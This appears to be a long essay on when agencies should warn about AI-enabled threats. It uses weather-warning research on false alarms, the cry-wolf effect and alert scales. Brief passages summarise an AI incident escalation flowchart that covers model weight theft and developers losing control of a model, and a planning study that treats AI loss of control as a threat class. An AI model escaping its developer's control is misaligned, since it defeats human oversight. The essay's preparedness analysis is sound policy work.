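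Brooks told The Christian Science Monitor that forecasters' skill had not changed and that they were using "a higher threshold for warning". The evidence for this is good. Changes in the mix of strong and weak tornadoes explain less than a tenth of the drop in hits, and warnings for severe thunderstorms, where nobody was pressing for fewer false alarms, barely changed in 2012. But at about the same time, forecasters also cut the usual length of a tornado warning from 45 minutes to 30, which would itself have lowered the hit rate and the lead time. Bewley and colleagues could not establish the cause themselves.

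The 2011 figures imply about 203 false alarms for every 100 tornadoes, and the 2015 figures about 135. (This is rough, because one warning can cover several tornadoes.) So for every 100 tornadoes, forecasters avoided 68 false alarms but missed 17 more tornadoes, or four false alarms avoided for each extra miss. That trade is worthwhile only if a false alarm does at least a quarter as much harm as a miss, which is hard to believe of a tornado that kills people. However, most of the extra misses were weak tornadoes, many of which hit only fields and forests, so the trade was better than the totals suggest, though nobody had worked out the harm from each kind of error beforehand.

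The hit rate also fell more than theory predicted. Brooks and Correia calculated that it should fall by about two points for each one-point reduction in the false alarm ratio, but between 2011 and 2015 it fell by nearly six. Some of this may be chance, since 2011 had many large outbreaks, which are easier to warn of, and some may be due to the shorter warnings.

Agencies can set targets without accounting for this trade-off. Brooks recalls an early goal of an 80% hit rate with a 50% false alarm ratio. If one in ten of the situations that forecasters consider produces a tornado, as Brooks and Correia assume, meeting that goal requires a *d′* of about 2.2. They estimate that the actual *d′* for 2008–2011 was between 1 and 1.35, so no threshold could have met the goal.

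The evidence behind warnings may improve, but it can also get worse. The National Severe Storms Laboratory's annual report, *2025 In a Flash*, describes how its Warn-on-Forecast system predicted a high chance of a tornado in Carter County two hours ahead. *Why the US may be unprepared for a deadly storm season* (Dineen, 2026) reports that five tornadoes touched down near Kansas City in April 2026 after an afternoon forecast of no chance of tornadoes. Late or missed weather balloon launches that morning, possibly caused by staff cuts, may have contributed to the error. In *Southwest severe weather outbreak raises concerns about NWS warnings*, Gerard (2026) doubts that the cuts explain the National Weather Service's wider problems with warnings. An agency that loses evidence has to accept more misses, more false alarms or both, as AISI had to during its testing pause in 2026.

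### Estimating *p* without a base rate

Without a long record of AI-enabled attacks, officials have to put something else in place of *p*.

Officials could break the probability into steps and give each a range. Suppose they think there is a 70–100% chance that criminals can get hold of a capable model this year, a 30–70% chance that criminals who have one will use it against a certain industry, and a 10–30% chance that a given firm in that industry has a weakness they can exploit. Multiplying the low ends gives 2% and the high ends 21%. That range is very wide, but it is enough to decide what two of the three invented recipients should do. The clinic should act because its 0.2% threshold is below the range, and the factory should wait because its 30% threshold is above it. Officials need a better estimate only for the company, whose 6.7% threshold is inside the range. The inputs are still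 guesses, though, and if all three are too high for the same reason, the true probability could be below 2%.

Some governments leave threats out of their risk assessments if they seem too unlikely. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) notes that Britain's National Security Risk Assessment excludes emerging risks that are more than two years away or have less than a 1-in-100,000 chance of happening in a year. The cost-loss rule has no such minimum. If a disaster would cost £1 trillion, even a 1-in-100,000 yearly chance would justify spending up to £10 million a year to avert it. When an event has never happened, nobody can tell a 1-in-100,000 chance from a 1-in-1,000 chance. That is the practical defence of a minimum, but it also means nobody can tell which threats fall below it.

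### Checking facts instead of estimating probabilities

Another approach is to decide in advance which observable facts call for action. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, built a flowchart that does this for AI incidents. They designed it to decide when an incident needs an international response, but an agency thinking about a public warning would ask many of the same questions. It has eight criteria:

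1. Did AI help to cause the incident?
2. Do existing rules exclude it, for example because it is military?
3. Did a model help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, did someone copy a model's weights (the numbers that make it work) out of its developer's control, or did the developer lose control of the model?
4. Does the incident share a root cause with earlier ones?
5. What kind of harm has it done, and how severe is it on a five-level scale?
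6. Does containing it require several countries to cooperate?
7. Would permanent damage in one country affect others?
8. Was it a near miss that revealed a weakness elsewhere?

A case gets an immediate "escalate" if the answer to the third question is yes, even if nobody has been harmed, or if it involves level 4 or 5 harm that spreads across borders. Less serious cases, including important near misses, get an "alert", and the rest are discarded. Escalating on the third question alone resembles the World Health Organization's rule that countries must report even one case of smallpox. In cost-loss terms, *L* is so large that a single confirmed case justifies action.

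Gomez and colleagues applied the flowchart to ten documented incidents. It rated five as "escalate", including the espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in 2025, two as "alert" and three as "discard". One discarded case was an alleged plot in India to use the poison ricin, in which investigators had not confirmed any role for AI. Another was OpenAI's alleged failure to tell the authorities about a user who had violent conversations with its system and later carried out a school shooting. That case failed the first criterion because AI had not helped to cause the shooting, although OpenAI's systems had flagged the user.

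The ricin result is poor if the aim is to warn people in time. The cost-loss rule implies that officials should act on much weaker evidence of AI's role when the possible loss is a mass poisoning than when it is a minor fraud, where demanding firm evidence makes sense.

The flowchart also worked poorly for harm that builds up from many small incidents. At one point, users of the chatbot Grok were generating about 6,700 sexualised images an hour of people who had not consented. No single image would count as severe, so the researchers could escalate the case only because the fourth criterion let them group the images. Even then, the harm didn't reach level 4 in any one category under the scale's numerical definitions. The decision to escalate must have depended partly on judgement, and another team might have decided differently.

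Gomez and colleagues think that current laws would miss more incidents than their flowchart does. Under California's SB 53, the theft of a model's weights counts as a critical incident only if it leads to death, injury or property damage, when it may be too late to warn anyone. The EU's AI Act covers breaches of fundamental rights, which a company can't easily detect in its own data. They prefer the measurable thresholds in the EU's rules for banks, such as a fault that affects 100,000 clients or lasts more than 24 hours.

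For continuous harm, they suggest watching for an unusual change in its rate, as banks do with fraud losses. This would suit AI-assisted cyberattacks, which are now too common to warn about each one. The NCSC in effect did this when it announced the rise in November 2026. But such a trigger needs an agreed definition of what to count and regular counts, which CISA has so far withheld.

The ten cases can't show how often the flowchart would raise a false alarm. The researchers chose notable incidents and included no large sample of routine ones that an agency ought to ignore, so even a flowchart that escalated every incident would not have missed a threat. Before using a flowchart to issue warnings, an agency should test it on several hundred ordinary incident reports and count how many it escalates.

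### Preparing to respond instead of predicting

Mengesha and colleagues doubt that governments can identify and rank AI threats in time. Experts' forecasts of AI progress differ enormously, and new abilities can appear suddenly. Even preparing for the right kind of disaster may not help much. Pandemic influenza topped Britain's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the plans didn't allow for spread by people without symptoms, which was central to COVID-19. Mengesha and colleagues argue that governments should instead work out what they would need to be able to do in many different crises.

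Their method, capability-based planning, comes from defence and emergency management. They consider four classes of threat: cyberattacks, biological attacks, loss of control over an AI system, and the use of AI to concentrate power. Within each class, they choose scenarios that differ in three ways, one of which is whether anyone intended the harm. This variety is meant to stop planners from preparing only for the crisis they already have in mind. US emergency planners, for example, once used a set of 15 scenarios, 12 of which involved terrorism.

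For each scenario, they ask whether a given government capability would be relevant, whether officials could improvise it in time, and whether anything else could replace it. They then rate how well it would work and how much harm it might do to others. A government can rank the capabilities, for example, by favouring those that help in most scenarios or those that matter in the worst ones.

So far the researchers have rated only 13 of 65 capabilities themselves, each at most twice. Officials could improvise only one of the 13, and some loss-of-control scenarios required 12 of them at once. Getting institutions to act together, at home and abroad, came near the top in almost every ranking. It dropped sharply when the researchers counted only measures that could stop a crisis outright, and limiting the use of an AI system came first. These results are too limited to support a budget, but two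 of the recommendations are cheap and sensible anyway. They are naming a lead institution for each kind of crisis and checking beforehand which contacts at AI companies and foreign regulators would help.

Capability-based planning can't replace a warning threshold. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't set triggers for action, so even a well-prepared government must still decide when to act. They also warn that disagreement about where a threshold lies, or whether someone has crossed it, can prevent a joint response.

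Preparation changes where the threshold should be. If rehearsing an emergency shutdown cuts its cost from 2 million to 1 million, the company's threshold falls from 6.7% to 3.3%, and it can act on weaker evidence. If the rehearsal also cuts the time needed to shut down from a week to a day, the agency can wait six more days for better evidence before it warns. Rehearsals cost money even in years without an attack, so they are worth most to organisations that expect to use the same response against several kinds of threat.

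## What false alarms do to later warnings

The threshold for a warning depends partly on *K*, the credibility that an agency loses with each false alarm. Officials often assume that this loss is large. Mackie (2016), in *'Deaf Ears'*, writes that agencies may delay a warning or play down a danger for fear that the public will tire of the message. If the loss is small, such delays leave people unprotected without good reason. Most research concerns tornadoes and hurricanes, and the results conflict.

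### The cry-wolf hypothesis

In the cry-wolf effect, earlier false alarms make people respond less to later warnings. It is named after Aesop's fable of the shepherd boy who shouts "wolf" for fun until nobody comes when a real wolf appears. The psychologist Shlomo Breznitz wrote a standard book on the subject, *Cry Wolf* (1984). False alarms could have this effect by leading people to think the next warning is less likely to be right, or by embarrassing those who responded. According to *False Alarms and Near Misses*, Breznitz found that people who act on a false alarm can feel foolish for having believed it and think they wasted their effort.

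Anyone who notices that nothing happened can learn from a false alarm, but only people who acted on the warning are likely to feel embarrassed. A resident who already knows that three in four tornado warnings are false has little to learn from another false one, so an agency's first few false alarms will probably do more damage than its fiftieth.

People don't always distinguish a mistaken warning based on good evidence from a baseless or dishonest one. When Trainor and colleagues asked Americans what a false alarm is, 41% described a reasonable prediction that didn't come true, but 35% described an alarm raised without good cause, including a few who accused forecasters of lying. Another 7% thought of siren tests and faulty equipment, and almost 9% couldn't say.

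### Tornado deaths and injuries

The most worrying evidence comes from casualty records. Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared US tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 in areas with different false alarm ratios. They used regression to estimate the effect of the ratio while holding other factors constant. When the local ratio was one standard deviation higher (roughly the typical distance from the average), a tornado killed 12% to 29% more people and injured 14% to 32% more. The ranges reflect different ways of drawing the areas and choosing the years.

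They also estimated that false alarms and short lead times caused about the same number of casualties, so the National Weather Service couldn't save lives by accepting more false alarms to catch more tornadoes, or by missing more tornadoes to reduce false alarms. If that was still true after 2011, the forecasters who raised their threshold for issuing warnings did less harm than you would expect from their lower hit rate.

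Warnings are meant to prevent deaths, so deaths are a better measure than survey answers. But casualty records don't show what the victims did. People in areas with many false alarms may have ignored the warnings, or something else about those areas may have made tornadoes both harder to forecast and deadlier. *Cry Wolf Effect* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) reports that Simmons and Sutter allowed for how often tornadoes struck, how strong they were and how much advance warning people had, which rules out the most obvious alternative explanations but not all of them.

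### What people did when a warning came

After each of 17 weather events between 2008 and 2010, Trainor and colleagues telephoned households in the affected county, usually within a month, and asked what people had done. They compared the answers from 804 completed interviews with each county's actual false alarm ratio over about three years. People in counties with higher ratios were less likely to have taken any protective action, especially shelter.

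Lim and colleagues found no such effect. In 2016 they ran four online surveys of 4,162 adults in 12 southeastern states, a region where tornadoes kill unusually many people. They asked whether people had acted after receiving a tornado alert, for example by going to a safe place or collecting supplies, and matched the answers with five years of county records. The coefficients and standard errors that both teams published make it possible to compare the results on one scale:

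| | Change in the odds of acting if the actual ratio is 10 points higher | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trainor and colleagues | −18% | −29% to −6% |
| Lim and colleagues, surveys 1 and 2 | +6% | −3% to +15% |
| Lim and colleagues, surveys 3 and 4 | +3% | −6% to +13% |

The odds are the number of people who act for each one who doesn't. If 60% of people would normally act, an 18% drop in the odds would bring that down to 55%.

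The intervals hardly overlap, so chance looks like a poor explanation for the disagreement. However, the interval for the telephone survey is probably too narrow. Everyone interviewed about the same event lived in the same county, so the 804 interviews contain at most 17 different ratios, and a few unusual counties could have produced the whole result. Trainor and colleagues urge "significant caution" and want others to repeat the work. Their sample also had problems, since only 11% of the households they tried gave an interview, and 31% of those interviewed were over 65, compared with an average of 13% in the counties they called.

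The online surveys covered many more counties but relied on participants remembering what they had done, perhaps long before. False alarm ratios also varied less. The average participant's county had a ratio of about 87%, and for roughly 30% of participants, every local warning in five years had been false. If the effect levels off as people learn what to expect, it would be hard to detect in these counties.

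In the telephone survey, having a family emergency plan was more strongly associated with acting on a warning than the false alarm ratio was. Having no plan was associated with as large a drop in the odds of acting as a 39-point increase in the false alarm ratio. The plan itself may explain only part of this difference, because cautious people are more likely both to make a plan and to take shelter.

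### What people believe about false alarms

Both teams also asked people how common they thought false alarms were, and the answers had little relation to the actual rates. In the telephone survey, 65% of people rated the frequency of false alarms in their area at 1 or 2 out of 10, although most of the counties had false alarm ratios above 50%. The online participants put the ratio at 39% on average, less than half the true figure. The correlation between a person's estimate and the county's record was 0.01, practically zero.

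It's therefore odd that the actual ratio predicted behaviour in the telephone survey when the perceived ratio didn't. One possibility is that people learn from experience without being able to estimate the ratio, as someone may stop trusting a car without knowing how often it breaks down. Another is that people respond to those around them. Where warnings are often false, a local broadcaster may sound less urgent and neighbours may stay outside. Or the ratio may be a proxy for some other feature of those 17 counties.

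In the online surveys, people who thought false alarms were frequent were more likely to say they had acted, and so were people who thought alerts were accurate. Lim and colleagues call this "counterintuitive". People who follow tornado news closely may both hold stronger opinions and act more often, or some people may choose high numbers on every scale. The result doesn't show that false alarms encourage people to take shelter.

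Participants in the online surveys mostly thought false alarms would do little harm. About 58% agreed that after one they would be more likely to listen to future warnings and follow directions. But 44% agreed they would be more critical of future warnings, and 38% that they would second-guess them, so some people evidently agreed with both kinds of statement. Participants also reported much more relief and gratitude after a false alarm than during a warning, and no more anger. These reactions count against the embarrassment theory, at least when responding to a warning means spending half an hour in a basement.

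Of those who gave reasons for not acting on an earlier alert, 1,341 said they hadn't thought the storm was a threat, and 868 said they had judged from past experience that they weren't in danger. Only 459 said they hadn't believed the alert was accurate. An agency that worried only about its reputation for accuracy would overlook the more common reasons.

Ripberger, Silva and colleagues (2015), in *False Alarms and Missed Events*, give more weight to people's beliefs about a warning system's accuracy. In a large regional survey, they found that people who thought the system inaccurate trusted the National Weather Service less, and that people with less trust were less likely to say they would take protective action in a hypothetical tornado warning. They matched the answers with official records and found that beliefs about accuracy depended partly on the errors people had experienced and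 partly on their knowledge and demographic characteristics. An earlier conference paper with the same title (Ripberger, Silva and colleagues, 2013) used an internet survey of 4,006 people in tornado-prone regions.

This supports the idea that errors affect beliefs, beliefs affect trust, and trust affects action. Each effect is only partial, so even a large rise in false alarms might do little to change how people act. The evidence that trust affects action also comes from what people said they would do. The study counts misses as errors too, which is a reason to include *M*, the trust lost to each miss, in the threshold as well as *K*.

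### A laboratory experiment

None of these studies could assign people to places with more or fewer false alarms, but *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015) did the equivalent in a computer game. LeClerc's doctoral dissertation, *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty* (2014), gives the details. Students played the manager of a company that treats icy roads. On each of 60 nights, they saw a temperature forecast and decided whether to spend $1,000 of play money on salt. If they didn't salt and the temperature fell below freezing, they lost $5,000. By the cost-loss rule, they should have salted whenever the chance of freezing was above 20%.

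Most players also got advice from a computerised aid. LeClerc and Joslyn set the aid to recommend salt at a 10%, 20%, 30% or 40% chance of freezing, depending on the group. The temperature fell below freezing on 18 of the 60 nights. The analysis covered 354 students.

| Aid advised salt at | False alarms | Missed freezes | False alarm ratio | Trust (1 to 6) | Compliance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
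| 10% | 38 | 0 | 68% | 2.3 | 1.05 |
| 20% | 29 | 2 | 64% | 2.6 | 1.16 |
| 30% | 18 | 6 | 60% | 2.7 | 1.17 |
| 40% | 8 | 11 | 53% | 2.8 | 1.00 |

The compliance score compares how often players followed the advice with how often players who never saw it made the same choices, so a score of 1.00 means the advice had no influence.

Trust rose when false alarms fell, as the cry-wolf hypothesis predicts. Compliance also rose at first, but fell back to nothing when the warning aid missed 11 of the 18 freezes. An agency that chose an aid by surveying only recipients' trust would therefore have picked the one they followed least.

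The effect was modest. Among players who had only the aid's advice, raising the threshold from 20% to 30% made no statistically significant difference to trust, compliance or decision quality. InsuranceNewsNet's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests* reports that LeClerc and Joslyn considered the effect moderate. Telling players the probability of freezing helped more than removing false alarms.

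The experiment is better evidence of cause than any of the surveys, but it doesn't quite isolate the effect of a false alarm. The aid with the most false alarms also gave bad advice, recommending salt when the risk was too low to justify the cost, so players were right to ignore some of it. The results for the 20% aid are more worrying. A player who always followed it would have had an expected cost of $920 a night, but players who had its advice without the probabilities averaged $1,050, only a little better than the $1,084 of players with no advice. They lost most of the benefit of a good warning system, and false alarms may be one reason. In an earlier version of the game, where almost 60% of the recommendations to salt were false alarms, players followed the advice for an average of three nights before abandoning it.

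### Repeated hurricane evacuations

Leaving home for a hurricane is a much greater burden than going down to a basement, so a false alarm should be more annoying. In the summer of 1996 the governor of South Carolina ordered almost identical evacuations of the coast for two hurricanes, Bertha and then Fran. Both came ashore in North Carolina instead. Less than two weeks after Fran, Dow and the geographer Susan Cutter had interviewers question 271 residents at shop entrances in two South Carolina resorts, Hilton Head and Myrtle Beach.

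*Crying Wolf* (Dow, 1998) reports that 42% of respondents evacuated for Hurricane Bertha and 60% for Hurricane Fran, and that 76% made the same choice both times. Those figures imply that about 21% stayed during Bertha and left for Fran, while only about 3%, perhaps eight people, left for Bertha and stayed during Fran. Only this last group behaved as the cry-wolf hypothesis predicts.

Fran was the stronger storm, so even more people might have left for it if Bertha had never happened. But when researchers asked interviewees about the next hurricane, only a few of the 21% who said they wouldn't leave blamed earlier false alarms. Most thought their home was safe, and 81% of them hadn't left for either storm, so they were mostly people who don't evacuate anyway.

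Dow concludes that officials had lost credibility even though evacuation hadn't suffered. Between 15% and 18% of residents named the Weather Channel, a cable television station, as their most reliable source, while between 6% and 8% named the governor's office. Of those who said their next decision would depend on circumstances, fewer than 2% mentioned official orders. But the interviews took place after both storms, so they can't show how much residents had trusted the governor before. People with access to satellite pictures and storm tracks may simply have less use for a governor's opinion.

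### Why the results differ

The studies disagree partly because they measure different outcomes. The experiment and the survey by Ripberger and colleagues both suggest that false alarms reduce trust fairly reliably. They affect behaviour less, because people also consider the danger itself, their homes, their children and what everyone else is doing. But even a small change in behaviour can lead to more deaths. If the share of people who take shelter falls from 60% to 55%, the share left exposed rises from 40% to 45%, an increase of an eighth. The casualty figures and the modest survey results are therefore more compatible than they look.

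Past false alarms may do more harm when people can't check the danger themselves. Residents can follow a hurricane on television for days and decide what to do, but they may have only 15 minutes before a tornado, so they rely much more on the warning. The evidence that false alarms have an effect does come mainly from tornadoes. However, this pattern is only plausible, because the hurricane study covered just two storms and two towns.

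Explaining false alarms may also help. *False Alarms and Near Misses* advises agencies to explain their errors and states that response usually doesn't fall when people understand why a false alarm happened, but it offers no data for this. LeClerc cites a study of warning systems for drivers in which people who could recognise the cause of a false alarm tolerated it better. The public's definitions of a false alarm also suggest that explanation could help, because it might move people from "they lied to us" to "the storm weakened". But when Trainor and colleagues tested whether people who think of false alarms as unjustified also believe they are common, they found a link in a simple correlation that did not hold in the regression. Agencies should explain their false alarms anyway, since it takes little effort and they owe it to the public.

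### The 1976 swine flu campaign

People who fear false alarms in public health often cite the US vaccination campaign of 1976. That February, a soldier at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, died of influenza. Laboratory tests identified a swine virus that scientists thought was related to the one behind the 1918 pandemic. In March, President Gerald Ford announced a plan to vaccinate the whole country. Vaccination began in October and reached more than 40 million people, but the pandemic never came. Officials suspended the campaign in mid-December after some recipients developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can cause paralysis. Later research put the added risk at about one case per 100,000 people vaccinated.

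These events can't show whether the false alarm destroyed Americans' trust in vaccines or public health officials, because the whole country received the same warning and there is no unaffected group for comparison. Trust in the federal government was also already low after the Vietnam War and Watergate. Above all, the vaccine injured people, which makes it hard to separate the effect of the injuries from the effect of the false alarm. If the vaccine had been harmless, the campaign would have been an expensive precaution against a disease that failed to spread, and many people might have felt the relief that tornado survivors report. The same side effects would have seemed acceptable if the pandemic had arrived.

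The campaign is therefore poor evidence about *K*, but it shows how a false alarm can do damage beyond wasted effort. The closest equivalent in cybersecurity would be an urgent warning that led hospitals to install an untested software update that crashed their computers, when no attack came. The hospitals would probably be slower to install the next update, even if they still believed the agency's warnings. An official who expects side effects should include them in *C*, the cost of acting, rather than treat them as a matter of reputation.

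### What carries over to AI-related warnings

None of these studies concerned AI, and most of their participants were members of the public deciding for their own households. The most important difference is probably that it's harder to learn whether a warning about AI-enabled attacks was a false alarm. A family that takes shelter from a tornado can look outside half an hour later, but a company that detects nothing after a warning can't tell whether the attackers stayed away, tried and failed, or got in unnoticed. Trainor and colleagues point out that even for tornadoes, nobody officially tells the public that a warning was a false alarm.

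Without feedback, recipients can learn little about whether a warning was accurate. The players in the road-salting game gave up on their adviser after three nights, but they saw the true temperature every morning. The directors who received the British ministers' letter of April 2026 had no such check. Few of them can have compared the letter with attack figures during the months when it looked like a false alarm, so it is unlikely that many consciously judged it an error.

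Recipients who can't see an agency's record will still form an opinion of it, relying more on what others say. After the US statement on encryption in December 2026, experts soon began correcting alarming interpretations of it. A company that followed the argument might well have concluded that the government had raised a false alarm, although the weakness was real. An agency can therefore lose credibility without issuing a false alarm, or keep it after issuing one that nobody notices.

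Security analysts get feedback on some warnings. When an agency sends them a list of addresses that attackers use, they can search their records, and they soon learn how often a search finds anything. Experiments with people in similar jobs suggest that this affects how they respond to later warnings. LeClerc cites studies in which operators responded more slowly to alarms that were more often false, including one of maritime students who used an automated system to spot disturbances. Some people match their response rate to the odds, so if a fifth of alarms are genuine, they respond to about a fifth of them. That is a bad strategy when ignoring one alarm can cost 30 million. I expect the cry-wolf effect to be strongest for these technical alerts and weakest for open letters to boards.

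Professional recipients are also less free to ignore a warning. A regulator, insurer or manager may require them to act whatever they think of the last one, and an organisation can write the response into its procedures in advance, much as families with an emergency plan had already decided where to shelter. But a security manager who persuades a board to shut down a factory over a false alarm may find it harder to persuade the board again. The embarrassment that Breznitz described could matter more at work than at home, because colleagues remember who raised the alarm.

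The motive behind a false alarm also matters, because people forgive an honest mistake more easily than a lie. If an AI company's warning proves false, some recipients will suspect it was marketing, which is closer to the lies of the boy who cried wolf than to a weather forecaster's error. A government that repeats the warning without evidence of its own may share the blame.

### A rough value for *K*

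The tornado surveys give at least a rough idea of how large *K* might be. The company in the cost-loss example saves 28 million by acting on a correct warning, and its threshold is 6.7% when false alarms do not reduce credibility. Suppose 60% of such companies act on warnings, and the agency has issued four warnings, three of them false. One more false alarm would raise its false-alarm ratio from 75% to 80%. If companies reacted as strongly as the people in the telephone survey, the share that act would fall by 2.4 percentage points, which would make *K* about 680,000 and raise the threshold to 8.7%.

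Each false alarm does less damage to an agency with a longer record. If the agency had issued 20 warnings, 15 of them false, one more false alarm would raise the share that were false by only 1.2 percentage points. *K* would then be about 160,000 and the threshold 7.2%. If the online surveys are right, *K* is close to zero and the threshold stays at 6.7%.

These figures count only the damage to the next correct warning. If the full 2.4-point drop lasted through five correct warnings, *K* would be 3.4 million and the threshold about 16%. The figures also leave out the trust lost after a miss, and including it would lower the threshold. The evidence is too weak to choose a single value, but it gives officials little reason to withhold a warning with a 20% chance of being right because the last one was false.

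Agencies could replace this guesswork with their own data. The free alert service that the British ministers promoted in April sends notices to organisations that sign up, and some of these notices will be mistaken. The agency could compare how quickly organisations respond to their next notice after a mistaken one and after a correct one. It could also explain the mistake to a random half of the affected organisations and see whether they respond faster to the next notice than the rest.

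## What the levels of an alert scale should measure

An agency that decides to warn must also tell recipients how seriously to take the warning. Most agencies use an alert level, such as yellow, amber or red. Recipients can understand a level at a glance, and a company can decide in advance what it will do at each one. Levels cause trouble when the agency and its recipients have different ideas of what increases as the level goes up.

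### Five possible meanings of one level

Suppose an agency issues an orange warning about attacks on payroll software. It could be using the colour for any of five things:

| Measure | What orange would mean |
| --- | --- |
| Likelihood | Attackers will probably strike |
| Severity | A successful attack would stop firms from paying their staff |
| Urgency | Attacks could begin within days |
| Certainty | The agency has strong evidence for its estimates |
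| Required action | Firms should install an update this week |

An attack's likelihood, severity and timing can vary separately, as can the strength of the evidence. An agency can have strong evidence that a devastating attack is unlikely, or weak evidence that a minor one will start tonight. If it combines all four measures into one colour, a payroll manager can't tell whether to call in staff at the weekend or wait until Monday.

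Taggart and Wilke (2025), in *Warnings based on risk matrices*, report that German weather warning levels are based on the strength of the hazard, British levels on the expected impact, and Australian levels on the action people should take. The Common Alerting Protocol, an international format for sending alerts to phones and other systems, has separate fields for urgency, severity and certainty. Its "certainty" field roughly matches what the table calls likelihood, so even specialists need to check each other's definitions.

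### Watch, warning and advisory

The US National Weather Service mixes measures in its three best-known alert terms. It issues a "watch" when a life-threatening event is possible, a "warning" when one is happening or about to happen, and an "advisory" when a less serious event is happening or about to happen. A warning therefore differs from a watch in likelihood and urgency, but from an advisory in severity.

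People tend to assume that the National Weather Service's three alert terms, "watch", "advisory" and "warning", are steps on one ladder. In slides summarising its research, the Service concluded that "almost no one understands 'Advisory'", although people still needed some message about lesser hazards. It considered replacing the words with colours, but these "failed as headlines". The US government had already dropped its colour-coded terrorism scale in 2011. According to the same slides, emergency managers either "prepare" or "act", which suggests that two words are enough for them.

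The National Weather Service decided to keep "watch" and "warning" and replace "advisory" with a plain description. Its *Advisory & Special Weather Statement transitioning to plain language* includes one example, "Heat index values up to 100F until 4PM", that readers can understand without knowing how alert terms are ranked.

The change has been slow. The National Weather Service's *NWS Advances Major Changes to Hazard Messaging Headlines* scheduled it for 2024 at the earliest, and the agency's *Hazard Simplification Project* later moved that to 2025. The page with the heat example gives no start date. The agency has gone ahead with smaller changes, replacing wind chill warnings with extreme cold warnings in October 2024, as WYDaily's *National Weather Service Revises Watches, Warnings and Advisories for Cold* (2024) reported. In 2026 it asked for comments on new headlines for fire-weather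 warnings. The delay is understandable, because broadcasters, local officials and software all depend on the old terms. An agency that has yet to create a scale for AI-enabled threats can avoid a similarly slow revision by testing its terms on recipients first.

### The Met Office matrix

The Met Office, Britain's national weather service, has graded its warnings by impact and likelihood since 2011. Forecasters choose a level for each, and a grid called a risk matrix gives the colour. The Flood Forecasting Centre, which the Met Office helps to run, uses a similar grid for England and Wales. The Flood Forecasting Centre's *Flood Guidance Statement* gave these colours in April 2026:

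| | Minimal impact | Minor impact | Significant impact | Severe impact |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **High likelihood** | Green | Yellow | Amber | Red |
| **Medium likelihood** | Green | Yellow | Amber | Amber |
| **Low likelihood** | Green | Green | Yellow | Amber |
| **Very low likelihood** | Green | Green | Yellow | Yellow |

Red has only one cell, so it always means that forecasters expect severe flooding. Amber has four cells and yellow has five. On a yellow day, forecasters may expect some flooded roads or see a very small chance that floods will cut off whole communities.

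One colour can cover such different floods because their expected losses can be equal. In an invented example, a 50% chance of £10 million in damage and a 10% chance of £50 million both have an expected loss of £5 million. By the cost-loss rule, a town could justify spending the same amount to avert either, but it would need to spend the money differently. Before the likely, smaller flood, it might close a few roads and tell shopkeepers to move their stock upstairs. Before the unlikely, severe one, it should work out how to reach people who need medicine if every road is under water.

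The Flood Forecasting Centre tells users to look at the likelihood and impact, not just the colour. It also rates a reasonable worst case instead of its best estimate, so floods will often be milder than forecast. A user who doesn't know this may mistake deliberate caution for poor forecasting. In its *Weather warnings guide*, the Met Office asks the public to read each warning in full and check which box forecasters have ticked on the grid of likelihood and impact. However, news reports and the Met Office's own app usually show only the colour, according to *The effect of likelihood and impact information on public response to severe weather warnings* (Taylor, Summers and colleagues, 2023).

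The matrix lets an agency that covers several threats put different hazards on the same scale, because its impact levels describe effects on people. In the Met Office's *What are the National Severe Weather Warning Service Impact tables?*, a "significant" windstorm loosens roof slates and injures people with flying debris, while "significant" snow strands vehicles and cuts off some villages. Fog has no "extreme" level, because drivers adjust to it after a day or so. A scale for AI-enabled threats could compare a hospital's loss of its computers with an outbreak of disease in the same way.

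In October 2026 the Met Office and the flood agencies adopted a common matrix. They had been using similar matrices differently, and Lattimore, Millard and colleagues (2026) write in *Common Warnings Framework for flood risk in England and Wales* that recent storms had shown the need for consistent messages. The new impact levels are minor, moderate, significant and extreme, and each likelihood level now has a percentage. According to Netweather's *Warning matrix update ensures UK alerts display accurately on smartphones and apps*, the change was also made because phone systems look for standard words such as "moderate" and ignore the colour, so they had been putting some British warnings in the wrong category.

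### Faults in risk matrices

Taggart and Wilke, who work for Australia's weather service, found two logical faults in the Met Office's matrix as published before the change. Some cells in the lowest likelihood row called for a yellow warning, and that row had no minimum likelihood above zero. Severe weather is always at least slightly possible, so a forecaster who followed the matrix literally would never stop issuing warnings. In practice, Met Office forecasters require some minimum likelihood before they warn.

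The other fault arises when a matrix treats each level of severity separately. Suppose an agency issues a yellow warning if any level has a probability of 10% or more. One forecast gives a 9% chance each of moderate, severe and extreme harm, and another gives an 11% chance of moderate harm and no chance of anything worse. Only the second forecast triggers a warning, although the first implies a 27% chance of at least moderate harm.

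Taggart and Wilke solve this by estimating the chances of "moderate or worse", "severe or worse" and "extreme". The forecaster marks one cell in each column, and the highest marked level becomes the warning. The dangerous forecast now gives chances of 27%, 18% and 9%, so it gets at least a yellow warning. In their example of heavy rain in Sydney, "moderate or worse" means more than 100 mm in 24 hours, and a 66% chance of that counts as "likely" because it falls between 40% and 70%.

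Precise definitions also make it possible to score warnings. If an agency never defines "significant impact", two forecasters who agree about the risk may choose different alert colours, and nobody can tell afterwards who was right. Taggart and Wilke note that the Met Office checks its impact-based warnings subjectively and that a recent attempt to check them more objectively ran into difficulties. An agency could define levels of cyber harm by the number of organisations affected or the hours a service is down, but it would need victims to report those figures.

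### Damage tags on US tornado warnings

The US National Weather Service added levels of severity to its tornado warnings after a tornado with winds of more than 200 miles an hour struck Joplin, Missouri, on 22 May 2011. The tornado killed 158 people directly and injured more than 1,000, according to the *NWS Central Region service assessment* (2011). Many residents had waited for a second sign of danger, such as seeing the tornado, before taking shelter. The warning for Joplin looked much like the routine warnings they had received before.

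In April 2012, five National Weather Service offices in Missouri and Kansas began a trial of impact-based warnings, as EARTH Magazine's *Tornado damage threat* describes. Forecasters could tag a tornado warning "considerable" or "catastrophic" to show how much damage they expected. Ordinary tornado warnings had no tag. The agency expanded the trial in 2014 and later adopted the format nationwide.

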